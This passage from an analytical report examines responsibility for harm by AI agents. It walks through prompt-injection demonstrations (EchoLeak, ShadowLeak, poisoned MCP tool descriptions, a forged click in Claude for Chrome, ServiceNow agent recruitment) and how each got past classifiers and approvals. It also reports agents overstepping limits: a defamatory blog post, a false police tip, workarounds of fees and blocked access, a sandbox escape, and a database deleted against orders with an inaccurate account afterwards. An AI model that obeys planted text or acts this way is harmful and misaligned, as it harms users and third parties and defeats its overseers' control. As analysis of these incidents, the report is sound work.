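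Even a correct match identifies only the account that the agent used. Suppose the agent making refund claims belongs to a small business and a stranger's email hijacked it. The protocol would lead to the business, which could switch the agent off, and that may be all the shop needs. The provider's log would probably also contain the stranger's email, because the model had to read it. But the log records the text that the harness sent to the model, so an investigator would also need the mail server's records to find out who wrote the email.

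## Reported cases in which an outsider's text steered an agent

The web searches found thousands of instructions to AI systems, but very little about what happens when a working agent reads one. Case reports from security researchers provide some of that information. Most describe demonstrations in which researchers attack a widely used product on accounts they control. A few describe real attacks, in which somebody planted text to gain from it.

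Like the cases on the Discord servers, a demonstration can show that an agent fails in a particular way, but not how often. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, so it matters how much the product's maker, or anyone else, has confirmed.

### An email that Copilot found while answering a question

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. Outsiders can't use an organisation's Copilot, but they can email its employees. In January 2025, Aim Security found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the demonstration.

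The user asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant passages and retrieves part of the attacker's email, which covers so many office subjects that many different questions would retrieve it. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tries to load the image, the request sends the information to the attacker.

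The attack is called "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot something. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but Ravia's account and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), both describe it as retrieving the email in response to a question. The user's prompt was therefore one cause of the leak, but many harmless prompts would have had the same effect.

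Microsoft had defenses against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed links to outside sites, and the Copilot page loaded images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all three. The classifier missed the email because the email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ordinary work emails are full of such requests, so a classifier can't block them all. The email also asked its reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave the user no sign that the email was involved.

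Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, it completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected and did not need to do anything.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known victims were test accounts. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. These scores measure severity, not how often such attacks happen or how many people the flaw has harmed.

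With some products, attacks are harder to detect, so the absence of known victims is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to send data from the inbox to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. An employer who found nothing in those records would therefore have little evidence that no data had been sent.

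### A tool description that changed after the user approved it

An agent can also read an outsider's text in a tool's description, without opening a message or a web page. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a program called a server offers tools and supplies their descriptions, which the harness puts into the context.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent that the user had connected to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server offering a random fact of the day. The second server's description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time that server started, it supplied a new description containing instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's next message to the attacker's number, along with the user's chat history.

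The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of MCP, because a server can influence the model before the model calls any of the server's tools. Requiring the user to approve every tool call doesn't help if the harmful text reaches the model without a tool call.

Cursor, the code editor in which Invariant ran the test, asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message before sending it. The confirmation box showed a bare phone number and only the beginning of the message, with the chat history out of view, and the user approved it. A record of the user approving both the tool and the message would make the user look responsible, even though the tool's description changed after it was approved and the user couldn't see the important part of the message in the box.

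Two days later, Invariant added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, the agent read it while listing recent chats, and the user's contacts leaked. This was somewhat harder to do, and Invariant suggests that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions because of training on an instruction hierarchy. If so, the training made this version harder but also made tool descriptions a more attractive place for an attacker's text.

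Invariant did not describe any real victims or a fix. A few days earlier, in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), it had warned that products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor were all susceptible to poisoned tool descriptions. No single company could have fixed the problem for everyone, though each could have told its own users when a description changed. Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, reports a June 2026 demonstration in which Google's Gemini followed instructions in a WhatsApp notification on a phone.

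### Real attempts by a scammer and by marketing departments

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews adverts approve it. The user of such a system would be an advertising platform, which would ask it to check the advert against the platform's rules.

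This was a real attack, written by a scammer to make money, but it may not have worked. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, says that the group knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in actual use. The page could cheat shoppers even without the hidden text, which would add to the harm only if it led a checker to approve an advert that it would otherwise have rejected.

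Unit 42 also found pages with text meant to make agents send unauthorised payments, leak data or destroy it. It rates the severity of these attacks, from low to critical, by the author's intent because it has little information about which ones succeeded, so a page rated critical may never have affected an agent. Unit 42's report is itself a web page with instructions for AI agents. A note near the top tells them not to follow the commands the report quotes, and most users would be glad if their agents complied.

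Ordinary companies are trying something similar with assistants that have memory. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt filled in. The prompt can include an instruction to remember the company as one to recommend. In Microsoft's illustration, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and weeks later asks the assistant for advice on cloud providers, and the assistant recommends the one that planted the instruction.

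According to AlgeriaTech News' *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries when it reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days. These are real attempts, but the count doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction or how many people bought something as a result.

These buttons put the outsider's text into the user's message, so someone reading the prompt from the day of the click would find the instruction there and might conclude that the user had written it. In the prompt from the day of the bad advice, they would find only an innocent question about cloud providers.

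### A forged click in the browser

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, demonstrated an attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work on websites where the user is already logged in.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension had nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. It started a task when the user clicked a certain element on Claude's website. Manifold found that another extension with access to that site could forge the click. In the default mode, Claude would ask for approval before reading anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", it would go ahead without approval. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 in the default mode and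 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

In this case Anthropic had written the whole prompt, and the outsider chose which of the nine tasks would run and when. The user had asked for nothing. Manifold classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but I think it is closer to a forged user request. An investigator who asked who wrote the text would be led to Anthropic, which intended the prompt only for users who clicked. It is more useful to ask what let the text into the context. The extension did, because it didn't check whether the click was genuine.

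This flaw was left over from an earlier one, ClaudeBleed, which had let other extensions give Claude any instruction. In May, Anthropic limited those extensions to the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this restricted the possible requests but not who could make them.

The evidence for this flaw is unusually good because The Hacker News inspected the current version of the extension and found the code Manifold had described. The attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had selected, so better model training would not have fixed the flaw. But the attack required a rogue extension already installed in the user's browser, and The Hacker News reports no thefts from actual users.

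Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July. In August, according to Belfiore's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* (2026), Anthropic added a control meant to limit prompt injection in the extension. Later that month it released the extension from beta with what GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) calls built-in defences against injection. A defence that looked only for hostile text would not stop a forged click, because the text the click triggered was Anthropic's own. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described another way an extension could control Claude, through a feature that Anthropic is retiring.

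### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to each other. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed how an employee with few permissions could exploit this. The employee counts as an outsider here because the agents were not supposed to follow that person's instructions.

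In the test AppOmni describes, Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in a new ticket's description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent read the instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, where Costello could read them. In other tests, agents gave an ordinary account administrator rights or emailed data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

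Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had made the request, which made them confused deputies in Hardy's sense. If the first agent had dropped to the permissions of the ticket's author before reading the ticket, as David C recommends for the NCSC, and the second had inherited those permissions, neither could have opened the confidential ticket.

ServiceNow's default settings let the agents find each other. Agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team and became visible to one another when a customer published them. Costello writes that customers often didn't realise this. The attack also depended on tools running without human supervision, and a customer could prevent that by having a person approve each sensitive action.

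### The same questions for each case

In the table, the last two columns leave out the attacker, who could always have prevented the attack by not making it.

| Case | Who wrote the deciding text? | Who let it in? | Whose permissions did the agent use? | Who else could have prevented it? | Who took responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email (demonstration) | The sender | Microsoft, whose software retrieved outside email alongside internal files | The employee's | Microsoft | Microsoft, which repaired it |
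| WhatsApp tool (demonstration) | The maker of the second tool | The user, who connected the tool, and the harness, which accepted a changed description | The user's | The makers of the harness, and perhaps a very careful user | Nobody, in Invariant's account |
| Scam advert (real attempt, success unknown) | The scammer | The advertising platform, if its checker read the hidden text | The platform's | The platform | Nobody so far |
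| Claude for Chrome (demonstration) | Anthropic, though an outsider chose when to use it | Anthropic, whose extension accepted a forged click | The user's | Anthropic, or a user who kept approvals on and read them | Anthropic in part: it acknowledged a wider problem but had not patched this one by mid-July |
| ServiceNow ticket (demonstration) | An employee with few permissions | The administrator, who ran an agent on the ticket | The administrator's | ServiceNow, through safer defaults, or the customer, through stricter settings | ServiceNow in part: it clarified its documentation and left the settings to customers |

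In every row, the agent used the permissions of someone who had not written the text that steered it. Checking what that person had typed would not have revealed the danger. These cases don't show that the claim usually fails, because security researchers look for such cases and have no reason to report the many runs in which an agent did what its user asked.

### Flaw, feature or the user's own risk

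Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a flaw in its product. This was easier for Microsoft than it would have been for the companies in Invariant's warning, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could fix the flaw for every customer at once. In 2026 it also treated as a product flaw another vulnerability that let an outsider get information out of Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes that vulnerability as fully mitigated, requiring no action from users.

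Such repairs block particular routes of attack. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that a lasting solution would need either a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly or extra controls around each agent. He also called five months a very long time for a repair, and attributed the delay partly to having to explain a new kind of problem to the right teams at Microsoft.

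ServiceNow replied that Now Assist was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. The reply has some merit because some customers want agents that can find each other and share work, and an administrator who knows the risk can separate them. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and so made the choice for every customer who hasn't read the documentation. AppOmni had a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it launched a product to protect Now Assist agents that same November (AppOmni, 2025). This is less of a concern because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

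Responses to reported flaws vary, even within one company. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company OX Security reported a flaw in the design of MCP in April 2026, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* notes that when researchers found that an agent could leak data through Anthropic's Slack tool, Anthropic no longer maintained the code. Anyone still using the tool would have to fix it or accept the risk. Google patched a flaw in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, within four days, according to SmarterArticles.

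In its replies about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic came closest to treating the risk as the user's. Manifold had also reported that a setting in the web address of the extension's panel could switch off all permission checks. Anthropic closed this report, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. That is a fair answer as long as nobody else can change the address, and Manifold agreed that no outsider could do so directly at the time.

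The same reasoning doesn't apply to the forged click. Someone who switches on "Act without asking" has agreed to let Claude carry out their requests without checking back, but not to let other extensions make requests. Anthropic didn't argue otherwise, and closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved before 9 June, and the relevant code was unchanged in July.

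Whatever the law says about liability, it seems unreasonable to leave a risk with people who can't see it or do anything about it. According to Ravia, customers could not have prevented EchoLeak through any setting or behaviour. A ServiceNow administrator could have separated the agents, but only if they knew the agents were connected. The WhatsApp user could have checked the phone number and scrolled to the end of the message, but had little reason to suspect a message that looked like the one they had asked for.

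## Reported cases with no attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody has planted text for it to read. The case that led Feenberg to ask for the prompt appears to be an example. The agent's operator has since published what they say the prompt was.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word article about him on its blog. Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the article as defamatory and as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*,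 roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side.

The operator ran the agent for six days and then came forward anonymously. In the account The Shamblog quotes, the operator calls the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders for almost everything, and blog often so they could read about its work instead of getting messages. Their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on its code, they typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

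The operator says they did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh and did not read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported the backlash, the operator told it to "act more professional". One sentence in their account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". As written, this is an admission that they directed the agent, but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

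If the account is true, the operator's instructions never mentioned Shambaugh, and the agent was reacting to his refusal of its code. That refusal was ordinary third-party text, since maintainers turn down code every day. The operator gave the agent a blog, told it to publish there, and discouraged it from asking first. A person reviewing drafts could have stopped the article.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

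The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets its persona. OpenClaw's standard version tells an agent that it is "becoming someone", while this one includes the lines "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, push back, and not stand down if it is right. It also includes the instruction "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule".

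Someone who read this file in advance might have expected the agent to be rude, but probably not to write an article about a named volunteer. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable for being so ordinary. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get a model past its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone.

It isn't clear who wrote the most combative lines. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Many lines read like a model's writing, but others contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment". The second mistake makes a human author more likely for the "Champion Free Speech" passage, where it appears, although an agent editing a file full of errors might imitate them.

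Earlier versions of the file could settle the matter. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version. The agent also posted a copy, which matches the operator's except that it lacks the last several lines.

The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. An investigator would therefore find only part of the agent's activity in each provider's logs. The investigator would also need to know which model was running when the agent wrote the article to determine how training contributed, because another model might have answered the same refusal politely.

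### Shambaugh's estimates

Shambaugh considers three explanations and divides the first into two versions. The odds are his.

| Explanation | Odds | Who supplied the text behind the attack? | What would the operator's instructions have revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction, using a persona the operator wrote | 75%, including the next row | The operator, in general terms, and Shambaugh, by refusing the code | A combative persona, but no plan to attack anyone |
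| The agent acted without direction, using a persona it had largely rewritten | Included above | Mostly the agent, influenced by what it had read | Perhaps nothing unusual |
| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator, if they ordered it | The order or the approval |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | That person | There might be no agent to instruct |

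The claim is clearly right if the operator ordered the article. If they only approved it, the idea may have come from the agent. If the agent had rewritten its own persona, the operator's original instructions might explain very little.

Shambaugh thinks the truth probably lies between the first two rows. His evidence includes a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active day and night on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The article appeared eight hours in. The agent also wrote posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than a person could have researched and written them. Their style is typical of AI, while the operator's post is more rambling, has spelling errors and uses a different kind of apostrophe.

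This makes a human author unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that no human gave instructions, because the operator could have sent one short message without interrupting the pattern. As on Moltbook, the timing of posts doesn't show who told the software what to write.

The argument that the operator ordered the agent's action rests mainly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, their account and the file could be invented, and there are no public logs of what happened outside GitHub. The agent's own statements don't help much, because it wrote that its operator gave corrective guidance only after the incident but also said it had deployed itself.

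As evidence that a person may have posed as an agent, Shambaugh cites an estimate that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure, which is too uncertain to add much support even to a 5% estimate of that possibility.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the agent matters less than people think. Either a person has a cheap, hard-to-trace tool for harassment, or software attacks people who obstruct it. This is a fair point for the next target, because the article would do the same damage in both cases. But the remedies differ. Requiring the operator to approve every post would stop an agent that acted without direction, but not an operator who wanted the article published.

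The dispute also produced a case in which responsibility was easy to assign. A reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, used AI to generate quotes about the affair and attributed them to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site's readers knew who to be angry with. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator wrote anonymously, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

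### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company itself was the operator. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.

Anthropic told Claude to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. One of the pages was about a homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description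 of the perpetrator. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The claim fits this case fairly well. Anthropic asked for example tasks on live pages, and filling in a form is an obvious example. A careful reader of the instructions could have noticed that nothing stopped the model from sending invented text to a real organisation. Anthropic similarly says that Claude seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

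But the prompt mentioned neither the homicide nor the tip form. Both entered the context through random selection, and the same instructions would have been harmless on a page with a search box. The model also had to decide whether a false tip counted as "destructive". Most people would know not to send one, regardless of what was on the list of prohibitions.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (Anthropic says 8 October), and then found it in the website's records. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not divert an investigation. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

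The tip was in Anthropic's records the whole time, and the delay partly reflects what the company was looking for. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. The company first searched for severe incidents and only later for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways.

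### What the agents did when something blocked them

Most of the other actions in the October report began with an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it, so it exploited a software flaw to run its own commands there. Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the server behind the map directly. While working on a researcher's statistics project, it also got data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee. In other cases, models used link shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

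Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. The people who set these tasks asked for an analysis or some statistics, which explains why the agents were looking for data, but not why they treated a fee or a failed connection as something to get around.

No outsider had tried to steer the agents, but outsiders had written some of the text the agents were reacting to. A page stating that data costs money is third-party text, and the agent should have let it limit what it did. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs could make it harder for the model to respect such limits, if it learned to dismiss genuine restrictions along with other third-party instructions.

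Persistence is often what a user wants. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and asking it to look at a program's dependencies to work out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared. Willison left the computer and returned to find the agent opening browser windows to investigate, although the prompt hadn't mentioned controlling a browser. This was harmless on the user's own machine, and rather impressive. A prompt that leaves the method open can lead to harmless or harmful results, depending on what the agent can access and what it has been trained to leave alone.

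An instruction to stop and report any blocked access might have prevented some of the October cases, but the prompt's author would have had to think of it, and the model would have had to recognise each obstacle as blocked access. Rather than rely on better prompts, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, built software that blocked all the report's cases in tests, and began changing its training.

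The company says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Rijo notes that the company reported the cases itself and did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. The report therefore shows that such cases happen, but not how often.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues cite the agent as an example of a system whose real objectives differ from its assigned mission. But an agent can also break into other systems while working on its assigned task, as Anthropic's models did in cybersecurity tests, so the intrusion alone doesn't show that this agent had a different goal.

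They also explain why it took both companies' investigations to identify the source. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, but it had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic which provider to call. OpenAI had the agent's records and had separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation.

OpenAI disclosed the incident and could hardly blame anyone else, because it had trained the model and was running the evaluation. Looking for whoever set the task would have correctly led to OpenAI, though the task's wording did not necessarily explain the intrusion. Chocron and colleagues class this kind of harm as unintentional because the operator did not seek it, but they explicitly leave open whether the operator is responsible. Disclosure doesn't settle that question either, since a company can admit that an agent was its own without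 accepting liability for the damage.

### A database the agent had orders to leave alone

In most of these cases, the prompt did not mention the harmful act. One exception is a case that the investor Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025. Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, then incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored.

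Read narrowly, the claim fails here, because the user's text prohibited what the agent did. A defender of the claim could reply that the prompt also contained a task, which the agent pursued at the expense of the prohibition. That may be true, but then we can't tell from the prompt alone which of two instructions the agent will follow.

Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. This protects the live data even if an agent disobeys its instructions. Adding another prohibition to the prompt would have relied on the agent to obey, which it had just failed to do.

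### Did the agents do what people told them?

In early August 2026, Seth remarked that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Seth was probably referring to those incidents. Anthropic later reran parts of them with changes, which makes them a good test of the remark.

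In each test, people gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because the test environment was misconfigured. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

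Seth's reading seems reasonable on these facts, and Anthropic initially described the incidents in a similar way, as closer to operational failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still took this view when reporting Anthropic's later findings, arguing that the environment had accidentally given the model false information, which the model treated as true.

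By then, Anthropic had changed its mind. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. In its new assessment, it found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. If the false statement in the prompt had caused its behaviour, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, after editing the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

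Anthropic also showed the original tool outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to identify signs of a real system. This suggests that something in the earlier context had distorted the model's judgement, but the test can't isolate the cause, because the copies lacked both the false statement in the prompt and the model's many hours of reasoning that it was in a simulation.

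Claude Opus 4.7 fits Seth's description better. It recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. One sentence in the original prompt stating which systems were in scope might have prevented this incident.

Training also made a difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

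Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If all the runs used the same prompt, chance and what the model found along the way must have mattered as well as the prompt. Ahmed reports that agents also wiped evidence of what they had done, which Anthropic did not find in its own incidents. In the most serious case, a human maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

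Ahmed argues that "going rogue" is a convenient phrase for AI companies, because humans no longer seem responsible if the public believes that agents act autonomously. Kate Crawford calls this "accountability laundering". The phrase is also misleading. A rogue agent would abandon its task for purposes of its own, but Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

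But saying that the agents did what people told them can also hide human choices, because many were never in the prompt. The UK institute left internet access on, Replit gave an agent access to a live database, and MJ Rathbun's operator let it publish without review. Somebody who read only the instructions would miss most of these choices, and would also miss the effects of training, which even the provider may struggle to explain. Anthropic searched its training data and past models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause.

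## How people, courts and statutes assign responsibility

People who assign responsibility after an incident usually know far less about the agent than its provider does, so they rely on legal rules and on intuitions like this claim.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with about 690 people in the UK and the US to measure how ordinary people assign causality and blame when an AI is involved in harm. In most versions, participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after talking to a user named Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

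| What participants read | User: cause | AI: cause | User: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentioned needing funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but with the AI described as a language model that plans and a tool that acts | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

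Participants agreed with the claim when the user had named the crime. When the user had asked only to "generate money quickly", they held the AI more responsible than the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Participants seem to have attributed an action to the user only if the user had specified the method.

Henry made essentially the same request in the second and fourth rows, but describing the AI as two components halved his rating as a cause. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating, even though the user in this version was at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised. Participants rated that developer about as causal as the AI. Different people answered each version, so differences between the samples may explain some of these gaps.

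People also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same decision. When an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack a bank, people rated that person about 92 for cause and 94 for blame.

These ratings don't settle who is legally responsible. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act (the "but-for" test). In the first study, participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without the user's contribution at 38 out of 100, although the scenario stated that his request had triggered the hack. A court would probably find that both the user and the AI met the test. It would then have to ask who owed the bank a duty of care, who could have foreseen the harm and who could pay for it. An AI has no money to pay with, even if participants rate it at 80 for cause.

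The scenarios also include no text from an outsider, which is the hardest case for the claim. Participants tended to assign most responsibility to whoever intended the harm, even if that party was far from the outcome. They might therefore blame a stranger who planted an instruction, but the studies can't show how much blame would remain for the user, the operator or the developer. The scenarios also stated as fact that the AI itself had chosen the crime, while after a real incident people often dispute whether the AI did so.

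### Four views of one leak

An invented case helps compare the main philosophical positions. A receptionist at a dental clinic asks the clinic's agent for a supplier's opening hours. A stranger has hidden an instruction in a review on the supplier's website. The agent reads the review and emails the stranger the clinic's patient list. The receptionist is the user, the clinic is the operator, and the patients suffer most of the harm.

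On the tool view, an agent is an instrument like Feenberg's typewriter, so the person who uses it is responsible. This is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't identify the responsible person. If a ladder collapses, we may blame its manufacturer. If a thief drives off in a delivery van, we blame the thief, and perhaps also the driver who left the keys in it. The user is responsible only if nobody else was controlling the tool, and the receptionist who used the agent to look up opening hours was not its only user, because the stranger used it to steal a list.

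Other writers fear a responsibility gap, in which an AI acts so independently that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to this idea, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But people may blame someone unfairly, so the ratings don't show that there is no gap. In the clinic's case, the stranger stole the list on purpose and clearly deserves blame, but nobody may ever find them, and everyone else may have taken reasonable care. A true gap is more plausible when there is no attacker, as with MJ Rathbun's article, although even there the operator had chosen to let the agent publish without review.

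The philosopher Luciano Floridi has written about harm that results from many small contributions, none of them seriously wrong. Each person's share of the responsibility may then be too small to change anyone's behaviour. The supplier published reviews without checking them for hidden text, the harness passed that text to the model, the provider had trained a model that obeyed it, and the clinic had given the agent access to patient records, so blame for any one of these could be shifted to the other three. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi proposes holding everyone who contributed fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless there is good reason not to.

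That would give all four a reason to fix their own part. It could also assign responsibility to people who had almost no control over the result, such as a company that sold some of the training data. Inyoung Cheong and colleagues raise this objection in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and the law, and note that some contributors may not know how others used their work. The survey suggests that responsibility doesn't shrink equally for everyone, since adding a developer or dividing the AI into parts lowered ratings of the user much more than ratings of the AI.

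A more practical proposal is to fix an agent's authority before it acts, for example with the delegation records that Surapani and colleagues recommend. If the clinic had specified that an agent searching the web may not open patient records, software could have blocked the leak. If the software had failed, it would at least be clear which safeguard had broken and who maintained it. But somebody has to think of the limit in advance, because a grant as broad as "run the front desk" would cover both the patient list and the email account.

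### What agency law offers

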